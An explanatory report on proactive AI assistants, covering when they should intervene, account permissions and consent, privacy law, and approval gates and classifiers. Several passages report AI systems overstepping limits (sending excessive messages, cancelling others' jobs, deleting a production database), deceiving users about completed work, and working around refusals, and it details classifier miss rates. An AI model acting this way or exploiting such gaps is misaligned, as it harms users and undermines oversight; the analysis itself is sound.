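The right moment also varies between people. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes a system that watches a task through a wearable camera and prompts the wearer with the next step. In a test with 20 people, some didn't mind unnecessary prompts, which were mostly reminders that came too early. One participant who already knew the task found it useless to wait for an instruction on a short, simple step. This is only one person's remark, but it makes sense that the better someone knows a job, the less they gain from a late prompt.

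In a one-week trial reported in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers felt the timing was good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment. An assistant can't infer this from the time or a calendar. Timing is harder in group conversations because one message interrupts everybody. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) collected judgements from people who had taken part in real group chats and allows for several acceptable moments to speak. It treats lasting disagreement between participants as real differences in what they want.

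In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, developers repeatedly asked for control over when and how they dealt with suggestions. The study recommends letting users set the timing, frequency and type of suggestions, and having the assistant learn from their behaviour as well. The participants came from the research panel of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and already knew the company's AI products, so probably few of them disliked such tools.

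### Models tend to do too much

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProactiveBench, an early attempt to measure whether models can make this choice. The researchers recorded what people did on their computers, including keystrokes, clipboard contents and web pages, and turned the records into descriptions of events. A model read these descriptions and either proposed a task or stayed silent. To score the results automatically, the researchers trained a second model on human judgements about which proposals people would accept.

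On 233 test events, nearly all the models of the time offered help too often. GPT-4o caught 98% of the real needs, but 52% of its proposals were false alarms. The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught every real need, but 65% of its proposals were false alarms. It offered help even when the user had only switched between two programs. Training on 6,790 simulated events lowered a small open model's false-alarm rate to 50%, slightly below GPT-4o's.

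Lu and colleagues also had the scoring model comment on each draft proposal before the agent made it. This feedback mostly led GPT-4o to make fewer proposals. Its false-alarm rate fell to 45%, but the share of needs it caught also fell, to 57%.

The models in that test are long out of date. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested ten more recent ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic designed Duet around. HALO simulates the email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet of 50 imaginary people, along with databases and files that the model can search. Its 400 scenarios involve a missing prerequisite, a blocked activity, a risk or an optional opportunity. At various points in each scenario, the model could do nothing, alert the user, prepare something or carry out an action. Twenty trained annotators then judged 8,000 responses and recorded what was wrong with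 the bad ones.

The annotators accepted 73% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 70% of those from Claude Opus 5.5, and 52% of those from GPT-5.6 Luna. In 61% of all rejected responses, the model had stepped in too early or gone further than its evidence or authority allowed. Premature help was almost three times as common as late help.

Staying silent at the right times accounted for much of the difference between models. The two best models did nothing in about 30% of cases, while six of the other eight did nothing in fewer than 5%. Pei and colleagues also compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same 623 moments. The Pro model intervened far more often, which raised its rate of acceptable interventions by 6 percentage points but lowered its rate of acceptable silence by 21. Frequent silence didn't guarantee a good result, however, as the small Qwen3.5-9B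 did nothing in a fifth of its cases and still reached only 42%.

The better models also checked records or files more often before alerting the user. Annotators accepted 59% of alerts that followed such a check, compared with 41% of those that didn't. Part of that gap exists because the two groups contained different models and moments, and adjusting for both leaves a difference of about 9 percentage points. Looking something up before speaking places little burden on the user, so it is probably the easiest improvement available.

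In one HALO scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator approved. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, so the annotator marked its message as excessive.

HALO's percentages don't measure how Duet or dots behave in daily use. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the scenarios, which deliberately include moments when help would be premature. The annotators came from similar backgrounds, and nobody tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI said dots would use. The acceptance rate also counts a reminder sent too soon and an unauthorised payment as one failure each, although Horvitz's rule would score them very differently.

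Real inboxes could be harder in one respect, because most emails need no response. Suppose 2 emails in 100 warrant a message to the user. An assistant that catches both and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will send about seven messages, five of them unwanted.

### Whose benefit the scores measure

Horvitz's rule compares expected value "for the user". Lu and colleagues instead train their agent to maximise the share of proposals that users accept. Acceptance is easier to measure than value to the user, but the two can differ because people accept offers they later regret and dismiss useful reminders, such as those about their taxes. *Proactive Service Agents* requires the agent's objective to include a benefit that the user endorses or that the task's participants share. This is sensible, but an outsider can't easily check whether a commercial product complies.

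A company that earns money from its assistant's activity has a financial reason to prefer some of the assistant's choices over others. In the worked example, suppose each message that brings the user back to the app is worth one extra point to the company. Asking now scores +9 or 0, so it beats silence whenever p is above zero. If the company instead gets a commission worth 20 points on every booking, including those the traveller approves, acting scores +30 or −20 and asking scores +28 or −1. The threshold for booking without asking then falls from 0.95 to about 0.90. Between those two figures, the traveller would be better off if the assistant asked, but the company would do better if it booked without asking. Tuning a model on clicks, purchases or accepted offers could have the same effect, even if nobody writes such a bonus into the software.

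Advertising could bias an earlier step, the search for possible actions. If an airline pays for prominence, the model may suggest its $140 seat and never mention a rival's at $95. The traveller can refuse the $140 seat but may not know there is a cheaper one.

In a post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and gave the example of booking a doctor's appointment without opening the app. That is a reasonable aim for a subscription business, and constant checking costs such a business money anyway. But spending less time in the product doesn't stop an assistant from steering a purchase, which it can do in ten seconds. The ChatGPT wallet requires the user's approval for purchases, Ortiz reports. Approval protects against unwanted purchases, but less against a poor choice of seller.

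According to Axios, Fidji Simo has compared proactive AI to the personal assistants of the wealthy and wants to make that level of support available to everyone. But wealthy people pay their own assistants, whereas Meta plans to take a cut of the transactions that Muse arranges. Assistants that users pay for by subscription fit Simo's comparison better. Companies could address much of the doubt about whose interests an assistant serves by publishing how often users reject unrequested suggestions and whether the suggestions change when a seller pays commission.

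An assistant that serves its user faithfully can still leave other people uninformed. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "an extension of you". Reynar, whose company sells a competing product, gives the example of a software supplier that emails an office manager to say a contract will renew a month early. The manager's dot may well flag the email to the manager, but the colleague who planned to cancel some licences before the renewal and the one who budgeted for it will find out only if the manager tells them.

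### When everyone has an assistant

The rule also assumes that one assistant's choice doesn't change the scores for another. This assumption fails when several people's assistants try to get the same thing. If a hundred passengers get the airline's email and their assistants all try to book the 8:40 flight, most of them will fail, even though the 9:30 may have had seats.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of nine agents choosing where to send requests left capacity unused when all the agents had the same information. Giving each agent a different random number reduced this waste. In two of the models, the same numbers produced markedly different results depending on whether the agents in a group shared one number or each had their own.

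Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) conducted the most detailed study of separate agents for separate users, *Worse Together*. They built 77 scenarios in which users shared something scarce, and compared a coordinator (one agent serving everyone) with teams in which each user had their own agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The users had asked for help in every scenario, so the study tests divided loyalty more than unprompted initiative, but proactive assistants will face the same conflicts.

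In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't, while a coordinator achieved 64%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen members, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Group scores were usually higher when this happened, but the users whose jobs were cancelled still lost them.

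The closest setting to Muse or dots involved group food orders, restaurant reservations and trip bookings. One user in each group had a particular request, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94% to 99% of cases, the request reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. In more than half of the team runs, Claude agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support. Claude Opus 5 identified those claims, including the ones its own teams had made, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against human ones.

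More communication wasn't always better. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, Opus 5 agents that could read shared patient notes but not message each other directly succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for those that could also message. The messaging teams' success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when the researchers told every agent not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call.

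No single fix worked everywhere. Adding a team leader improved the sharing of the computing budget, but giving one agent sole control of checkout barely improved the group orders. A simple block that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages helped more. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with the block in place, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% when rerun without it. The block was part of the shared ordering system, so in practice the shop or booking site would have to install it, and OpenAI or Meta couldn't do so alone. A group of friends using different companies' assistants couldn't count on having a coordinator either.

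## What users agree to when they connect their accounts

An assistant can act only on accounts that someone has given it access to. Users give this access in stages, on different screens and sometimes months apart. The table lists the stages the traveller goes through when setting up a dot with a Gmail account.

| Stage | What the traveller sees | What the dot can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Create the dot | A set-up process in ChatGPT | Work between conversations, starting with what ChatGPT already remembers |
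| Connect Gmail | Google's list of the permissions that OpenAI wants | Reach the whole mailbox |
| Leave memory on | A switch in ChatGPT's settings | Reuse what it learns from email in later tasks |
| Choose a permission level | Options from "Always ask" to, for some apps, "Allow all actions" | Anything from asking before it reads to acting without further questions |
| Answer an approval card | Buttons such as "Deny", "Allow once" and, in some cases, "Always allow" | Take this one action, or similar ones from then on |

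The last two rows describe ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains. Dots also have Custom Rules for the user's preferences, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Unless the traveller writes a rule about rescheduled flights, nothing in these stages mentions them, so the traveller agrees to kinds of access and the dot later decides how to use that access.

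### Tokens and scopes

ChatGPT sends the traveller to a Google page, where they sign in and see what OpenAI is asking for, so OpenAI doesn't receive their Gmail password. If they approve, Google issues a token, a long string of characters that OpenAI's software attaches to its requests in place of a password. This procedure, called OAuth, usually also provides a second token, which the software uses to get a new one when the first expires. An assistant can therefore open the inbox at 11 p.m. three months later without anyone signing in again.

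Each token carries one or more scopes, which are named kinds of access. In Google's published list for Gmail, the "metadata" scope lets an app see labels and headers but not the text of an email. "Readonly" lets it read all messages and settings, and "send" lets it only send email. "Modify", which OpenAI lists for ChatGPT, lets an app read, write and send email, and the only thing it doesn't allow is deleting email permanently without going through the trash.

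The traveller wants the assistant to watch for emails from an airline, but no Gmail scope is limited to a single sender or trip. The narrowest scopes for reading messages work only while the user has an add-on open inside Gmail, so an assistant that works at night can't use them. There is also no scope that allows writing drafts without sending them. An assistant that is supposed to leave every draft for the user's approval therefore has a token that allows it to send them, and only the AI company's software prevents it from doing so.

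Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope they can, but users can't do much to narrow it themselves. If the traveller approves only some of the permissions, ChatGPT replies that all of them are required, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells them to go back and choose "Select all". They can connect fewer Google apps, but must grant everything requested for each one. OpenAI has a practical reason to require this, because missing scopes cause errors that are hard to trace. But a traveller who wants ChatGPT only to read email has to rely on ChatGPT's own setting, "Allow read actions".

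That setting controls when ChatGPT asks the user for approval. It doesn't change which actions Google will accept, so if OpenAI's software wrongly treats an action as harmless, Google will still carry it out. Switching from "Allow all actions" back to "Always ask" doesn't reduce what the token permits.

Many websites have no scopes. Once a dot has signed in to the airline's site with a stored password, it can probably reach most of what the traveller can, including saved passport details and air miles.

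### What the companies keep and use

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, so a remark a user made to ChatGPT a year ago could affect what the dot books today. ChatGPT may also save relevant information from connected apps, although some sources block this.

Connecting an account also lets the assistant pass information on, which the traveller may not expect. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks Canva, a design service, for a flyer. If ChatGPT's memory includes the fact that the user runs a dog-walking business, Canva may receive that too. ChatGPT can also use information from apps when it writes web searches.

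The table compares the rules for ChatGPT in late 2026 with those Google published in the summer for Gemini, the app that includes Spark.

| | ChatGPT, personal plans | ChatGPT, workplace plans | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes apps available | The user installs and connects them | On by default in Business; new apps generally off in Enterprise until an administrator allows them | The user chooses which to connect |
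| Training on app data | Possible if "Improve the model for everyone" is on; narrower rule for Google apps | Not by default | On summaries, excerpts and inferences, if "Keep Activity" is on |
| What remains after disconnecting | Chats, files and memories | The same; shared connections may also stay active | Gemini activity, for 18 months by default |

OpenAI says it doesn't train its general models directly on data from connected Google apps, even if "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It makes exceptions for conversations that users submit as feedback, material they paste in, and anything included in ChatGPT's responses. The last exception matters most for a proactive assistant, which mainly writes messages about the user's email. If a morning briefing mentions that a client is having surgery on Friday, OpenAI can train on that detail unless the user has turned the setting off.

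Google's rule has a similar effect. Google trains models on the summaries and excerpts that Gemini produces to answer the user, though not directly on the user's inbox. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* says that when an email is short, the summary "may just be the email".

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined an earlier OpenAI agent and noted that the training setting was on by default for ordinary users. The campaign group argued that training should be opt-in and that nobody should need a guide to turn it off. This seems right at least for connected accounts, because other people wrote much of what is in an inbox.

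Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if this changes. OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT, but its *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* doesn't mention advertising, so a user deciding whether to connect an inbox can't learn from that document whether OpenAI would use their email for ads.

### Withdrawing access

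Connecting Gmail takes a few taps, but undoing it takes several steps. Pausing a task that responds to new email stops that task, but the mailbox is still monitored until the traveller disconnects Gmail. Disconnecting doesn't remove existing chats, saved files or memories, so the traveller has to delete those too. Turning off memory doesn't disconnect anything. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already edited them so they are no longer linked to the user or has to keep them for security or legal reasons.

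Google's process is much the same, except that if a human reviewer has looked at a Gemini chat, Google may keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but an email quoted in a chat may still name the people involved.

### When an employer turns it on

In a workplace, an administrator first decides whether employees can create an agent. OpenAI's help page says that dots became available by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces on 18 November, unless an administrator opted out. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026) points out that this default lets employees create an agent but doesn't give each of them one. An administrator who wants to keep the payroll team from using dots has to check every role its members hold,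 because one role can grant access that another withholds.

Employees usually still have to connect their own accounts, but administrators decide a lot beforehand. For Microsoft's email, calendar and Teams, an administrator can approve permissions for the whole organisation. ChatGPT lets administrators remove optional permissions before this approval, but Microsoft's final screen offers only "Accept" and "Cancel", with no checkboxes for individual permissions, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. For many apps, administrators can also choose whether actions added later are turned on automatically.

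Since September, teams on Enterprise plans have also been able to share a connection, so members don't have to connect separately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* explain that the connected account determines what a shared task can reach. A task might therefore use files that some team members couldn't open themselves.

The employer may also see what the assistant reads. In Enterprise workspaces, authorised administrators can get records of app activity, which can include requests sent to an app and information from its replies. An employee who connects a personal calendar to a work dot could reveal a hospital appointment to the employer. Administrators on the smaller Business plan don't automatically get access to private conversations.

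### Agreeing to actions nobody has thought of

A single action, such as booking a seat on the 8:40 for an extra $60, is easy to understand. A standing permission is harder because it covers cases that nobody has thought of yet. In August the traveller told the assistant to take the nearest earlier flight for under $100 more and "tell whoever I am meeting", probably with clients in mind. If the meeting in November is a job interview with a competitor, the assistant will follow the same instruction and write to the interviewer from the traveller's work address.

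The traveller couldn't have listed that case in August, but could have understood the limits of the permission, such as how much the assistant may spend, whom it may contact and from which account. Consent to unknown actions can be informed if the user knows the worst that the permission allows. The $100 limit meets this condition, but "whoever I am meeting" doesn't because it could be anyone.

OpenAI decides which actions count as low-risk under ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" setting. It gives examples of actions that may need more review, such as sending an email, editing a file or making a purchase, but no complete list, so users can't know exactly what they are allowing. Google also warns that Gemini will have access to whatever users later add to a connected app, so someone who connects an inbox of receipts also gives Gemini access to any letters from a doctor that arrive later.

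The best argument for broad permission is that constant approval requests slow users down and lead them to approve carelessly. Users also can't predict every permission they'll need. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes approving every small update ChatGPT makes to a project list in Notion, a note-taking and database app.

That user proposes only narrow remedies, however, such as standing approval for one particular action, for selected databases, or for bulk updates over the next 30 minutes. Any of these would remove most of the interruptions without giving ChatGPT unrestricted control of the account.

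The case for narrow, expiring permission is that circumstances change and people forget what they agreed to. But a fixed expiry date can be clumsy. If airlines reschedule the traveller's flights twice a year and the permission lapses every 90 days, the traveller has to renew it about four times a year to avoid answering two questions. Permission to archive newsletters every day would need the same four renewals, but they would avoid hundreds of questions.

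For flights, tying the permission to the trip would work better. When the traveller books, the assistant could ask, "If the airline moves this flight, may I rebook for up to $100 more and tell the client?" By then the traveller knows who the meeting is with, and the permission ends when the trip does. The assistant could still act at night.

Some products already limit what a user's permission covers. OpenAI requires separate confirmation for each financial trade made through a plugin, whatever permission the user has saved. In Enterprise workspaces, a small web app built with ChatGPT Sites can read a visitor's connected accounts only while the visitor is using it, and background tasks can't reuse that access. Broad permission makes sense for tidying the user's own files, where mistakes are easy to reverse. Permission to spend money or contact other people should specify an amount, the people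 and an end date.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's very similar law matter for dots now that they are available in Europe. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases, which include consent, for each purpose for which it uses personal data. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give.

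Tapping "Allow" gives a company technical access to an account, but the company may rely on a legal basis other than consent for using the data. In its notice, Google cites its contract with the user as the basis for providing Gemini, including the use of connected accounts. It cites "legitimate interests" for improving its models, and consent for certain features, including Memory. Users can withdraw consent at any time. Where Google relies on legitimate interests, they have to object, and Google can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

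The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in its 2019 guidelines on contracts that improving a service is generally not necessary for providing it, so a company usually can't justify training on a customer's data by pointing to the contract. The Board's 2020 guidelines on consent call for separate consent for each purpose. OpenAI's retired Pulse feature came close to this. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, users who had connected Gmail or Google Calendar still had to switch on "Allow proactive activity" before Pulse could read those accounts in the background.

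The same guidelines describe employees' consent as unlikely to be freely given, because refusing an employer is risky. A European employer that offers dots to its staff should therefore find another legal basis, such as legitimate interests, and tell staff what it can see.

The GDPR also limits companies to using data in ways compatible with the purpose they collected it for, which raises the question of whether a dot can start with ChatGPT's memory of its user. OpenAI could argue that the uses are compatible because the chatbot and the dot both exist to help the same person. This is fairly convincing when the dot uses an old remark to suggest a flight, but less so when it repeats the remark to an airline or a client. Regulators consider a new use's consequences as well as its similarity to the old one, and an agent can cause consequences that a chatbot can't because it contacts other people.

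### People who never agreed

The client in Boston has seen none of these screens, but the assistant reads the client's emails and may remember what they contain. Depending on a user's settings, Google also uses their photos to infer their relationships with the people pictured. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add information about their friends, family and contacts to Muse's memory, and that those people have no way to opt out. The figure is Meta's total user base, so it indicates the potential scale of the problem rather than the number of people Muse has information about.

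Email has never been fully private. The traveller could always show the client's message to a secretary, and email providers have scanned messages for spam for decades. But an assistant can also combine scattered remarks into a lasting profile. One email mentions a hospital, another a new address, and a calendar entry shows who was there. The client chose to tell the traveller each of these things without agreeing to have a company's software put them together.

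The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household reasons, so a traveller who lets an assistant read family emails is probably exempt. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant, or a business trip, for which the traveller's employer may also be responsible. Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis when Gemini handles other people's data to answer a request, and gives the example of summarising an email from a named contact. That basis is reasonable for a summary the user asked for, but harder to defend for a profile that an assistant builds unasked and keeps for months.

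Legitimate interests alone are not enough for data about health, religion and some other sensitive subjects. A company often needs explicit consent from the person concerned, and the traveller can't give that on the client's behalf. A company that gets personal data from someone else must normally also inform the person within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. AI companies will presumably argue that this exception covers writing to everyone who appears in a user's inbox. Doing so would also mean contacting strangers about their private correspondence. But without some notice, the client can't use the right to object, because they don't know the company is using their data.

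Muse is available only in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. People there depend mostly on state laws and on what the companies promise.

AI companies could reduce the problem by having assistants use other people's information for the task at hand and then discard it, unless the user asks to keep it. They could also let people mark their messages as off limits to assistants. OpenAI already offers employers a similar control. In Enterprise workspaces where it is available, administrators can stop ChatGPT from reading Outlook emails that carry certain sensitivity labels. The client in Boston, however, has no such label to put on an email to the traveller.

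## How an action is approved before it is taken

An assistant with access to an email account can send email from it, but someone or something still has to decide whether a particular email should go out. This happens at an approval gate, where the harness holds an action until a person or a separate check allows it.

Suppose the dot in OpenAI's television example has noticed the $300 price cut, and the store accepts price-match claims by email. At 11 p.m. the dot has drafted a claim for a $300 refund, with the order number included and the receipt attached, but hasn't sent it.

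### One email at the gate

The gate first classifies the action by risk. *Safety and approvals*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes how the company's own agent separates tools that only read data from tools that create, update, delete, send or post it. Each tool has its own "Always allow" switch. The split between reading and writing is easy to apply, but it treats an emailed refund claim and an emailed letter of resignation alike.

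AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an opinion piece by a design consultancy, sorts actions by how much is at stake and whether the user can undo them. The assistant would carry out all reversible actions without asking, but list the large ones in a digest for the user to review later. A fixed rule would decide small irreversible actions, and only large irreversible ones would need live approval. A rule would handle the refund claim, for example, because it can't be unsent but a mistaken one does little harm. The digest is the weak point of this scheme, because a colleague could quote a wrong spreadsheet figure to a customer before the user reviews and corrects it.

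The gate then applies the user's own rules. KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT's Dots Reach Plus and the UK* (2026) gives the example of a rule that lets a dot draft emails but makes it check with the user before sending them. Under that rule, the claim waits for the user's approval. A rule such as "claim any refund under $500" could let the dot send it without asking.

Next, the email goes through a check that must not depend on the model that wrote it. The check can be ordinary code, a second AI model or both. Code can compare the recipient's address with the one on the receipt, and a second model can judge whether the user ever wanted help with refunds.

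If the email passes and the rules require the user's approval, the harness asks for it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises prompts such as "Allow this action?", which give the user almost nothing to judge by. A useful prompt would show the recipient, the amount, the full text and the attachment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from a mistake.

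Even a detailed approval prompt can mislead if it covers only one step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a prompt that links the action to earlier ones and states their combined effect. For example, a user may allow the dot to open receipts and email stores, but forbid it to give out their home address. Emailing a store a claim with a receipt that shows the address would break that rule, even though each step looks fine on its own.

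If the user approves, the harness should send exactly the email they saw, and any later change should need a new approval. If the user refuses, the harness reports the refusal to the model, which may try another approach. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and they couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. A dot that can't email the store might fill in the store's web form instead, so the gate should apply the refusal to the refund claim, however the dot tries to submit it.

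### What dots, Muse and Duet let through

KBY Technologies reports that a dot's background research has the tightest limits, since it can't send email, change anything in the user's apps or control a browser. For other work, the user's settings and Custom Rules determine what the dot can do without asking, and OpenAI adds a separate check before the dot acts. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's help pages, reports that OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking, and that users have to carry out the most sensitive steps themselves, such as changing a password or transferring money.

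After a user approves a login to a website, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Someone who approves a login to a store on Monday may not be asked again on Thursday. A separate setting controls which websites the dot may open. With "Always ask", it needs approval for each new site. OpenAI also offers "Always allow" but recommends against it.

Meta designed Muse assuming that someone may be attacking the agent through the data it reads. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes how the agent runs in an isolated part of its virtual machine and contacts the outside world only through Sentinel, a separate process it can't override. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta's promise that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it.

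Sentinel's approval is different from the user's. Muse loads web pages and checks inboxes all day, so Sentinel must allow most of this traffic without asking anyone. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), Sentinel stops Muse when Muse tries to transfer money, buy something or send an email.

Duet's approval list covers signing as well as sending, paying and deleting. Anthropic also checks Duet's actions with the "auto mode" classifier it built for its coding agent, Claude Code. Another classifier checks each message for leaks of sensitive information.

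| Assistant | Goes ahead without asking | Needs the user | The refund claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Background research; other actions that settings and Custom Rules allow | Payments and bookings; users change passwords and transfer money themselves | Depends on the user's settings and rules |
| Muse | Work inside its virtual machine; outside contact that Sentinel allows | Sending email, purchases, money transfers | Waits for the user |
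| Duet | Reading, drafting and preparing | Sending, paying, signing, deleting | Waits for the user |

These lists are easy to understand, but an action's type doesn't always show how much harm it can do. An assistant that changes a price in a shared quotation hasn't sent, paid, signed or deleted anything, but a customer could see the new price within minutes.

### Enforced rules and instructions

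A company can implement "always ask before sending" in two ways. It can put the sentence in the model's instructions and rely on the model to comply. Or it can program the harness not to run the send tool without a record of the user's approval, whatever the model outputs.

*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a home-made assistant whose harness enforces approval for changes to data. The harness treats every tool as able to change data unless the tool's description marks it as read-only, so a new tool needs approval by default. The model can only queue a change. The app then shows the user a confirmation box, and their approval covers that exact change, byte for byte, for at most ten minutes. To reduce how often it asks, the app can show up to six similar changes at once.

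In Lambert's assistant, a model can't initiate any change in the background, so the assistant couldn't send the refund claim overnight. Lambert accepted this limit for security. An AI company that markets its assistant as able to work overnight can't easily accept the same limit.

An enforced rule guarantees only that the send tool won't run without approval. The user may still approve an email without reading it, and other actions may need approval too. Opening a web page normally counts as reading, for example, but some links in emails confirm a cancellation as soon as they are opened. An agent with a browser may also be able to send a message through a website without using the email tool. The protection therefore depends on whether the developers identified every action that needs approval.

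An instruction to ask for approval guarantees much less than an enforced hold. The model may misread the instruction or prioritize finishing the task over following it, and the harness may drop it when condensing a long history. Lambert mentions a company founder whose coding agent deleted the firm's production database and all its backups with one request to a cloud provider. An enforced hold on deletions would have blocked that request until someone approved it.

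Instructions can cover cases that code can't recognise. A simple program can't apply "don't contact my sister about money while she's looking for work", because that requires understanding what an email is about. A second model can apply such a rule, and the harness can block the action until that model has answered. This guarantees that the check happens, but the second model can still make the wrong decision.

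Companies also train models to ask at the right moments. According to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026), Meta designed its Muse Wonder models to check with users before important actions, but it still recommends human confirmation before irreversible ones. That recommendation is sensible because training makes a model more likely to ask but can't ensure it always will.

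A newer model can also behave worse than an older one. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped in September, regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, as Newsroom America reported.

A user's rule against sending emails unasked might work with one model and fail after a routine upgrade, unless the harness enforces it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, as one layer of protection alongside blocking safeguards and monitoring.

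### Approving without reading

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Claude Code, which used to ask programmers for permission many times a day. In an early article on auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

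A high acceptance rate for commands doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people engage more with a question about the direction of the work than with repeated questions about individual commands.

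Anthropic then directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. An outside research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

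The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk, and real users might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to replace the prompts. But neither point easily explains the decline during a session, since the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

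*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, actions were approved automatically, and in 31, prompts told the user too little. Some cases involved both. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

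Proactive assistants ask fewer questions than coding agents, and spread them across the day. AI Guild Blue, citing the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, reports that people who monitor a mostly normal stream become much worse at spotting problems within about 30 minutes. That applies less to someone who gets five questions a day. But if the first two hundred emails were all fine, that person could still start approving them out of habit over several weeks.

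*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that users may keep approving actions out of fatigue, habit or pressure to get on with work. An assistant that learns from its user might take a hundred such approvals as a sign that the user trusts it to send emails without asking. It should therefore ask the user before treating repeated approvals as standing permission.

### Automatic checks

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a model makes most approval decisions instead of the user. The model allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude then tries another approach to the blocked ones. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the same plans.

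Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode checks actions. Fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, which a programmer can review and reverse. Most other actions go to a classifier. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons through the decision. The first pass alone would block 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second pass cuts this to 0.4%, but also clears some harmful actions that the first had caught.

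The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve a bad action, which matters most with a deceptive model. But the classifier also can't trace where a detail came from. With the refund claim, it could tell that the user wanted the money and that the agent was about to email a certain address, but not whether the agent had copied the address from the receipt or a fraudulent website, or made it up.

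When the classifier blocks an action, the harness gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide. The three-block limit helps with the practitioner's problem of an agent that keeps trying other routes, because it brings the user back before the agent has tried many.

Anthropic has published several measurements of the classifier's errors. The first three rows of the table come from the early article, and the last two from August, after further work on the classifier.

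| Test set | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | — | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | 17% | — |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | — |
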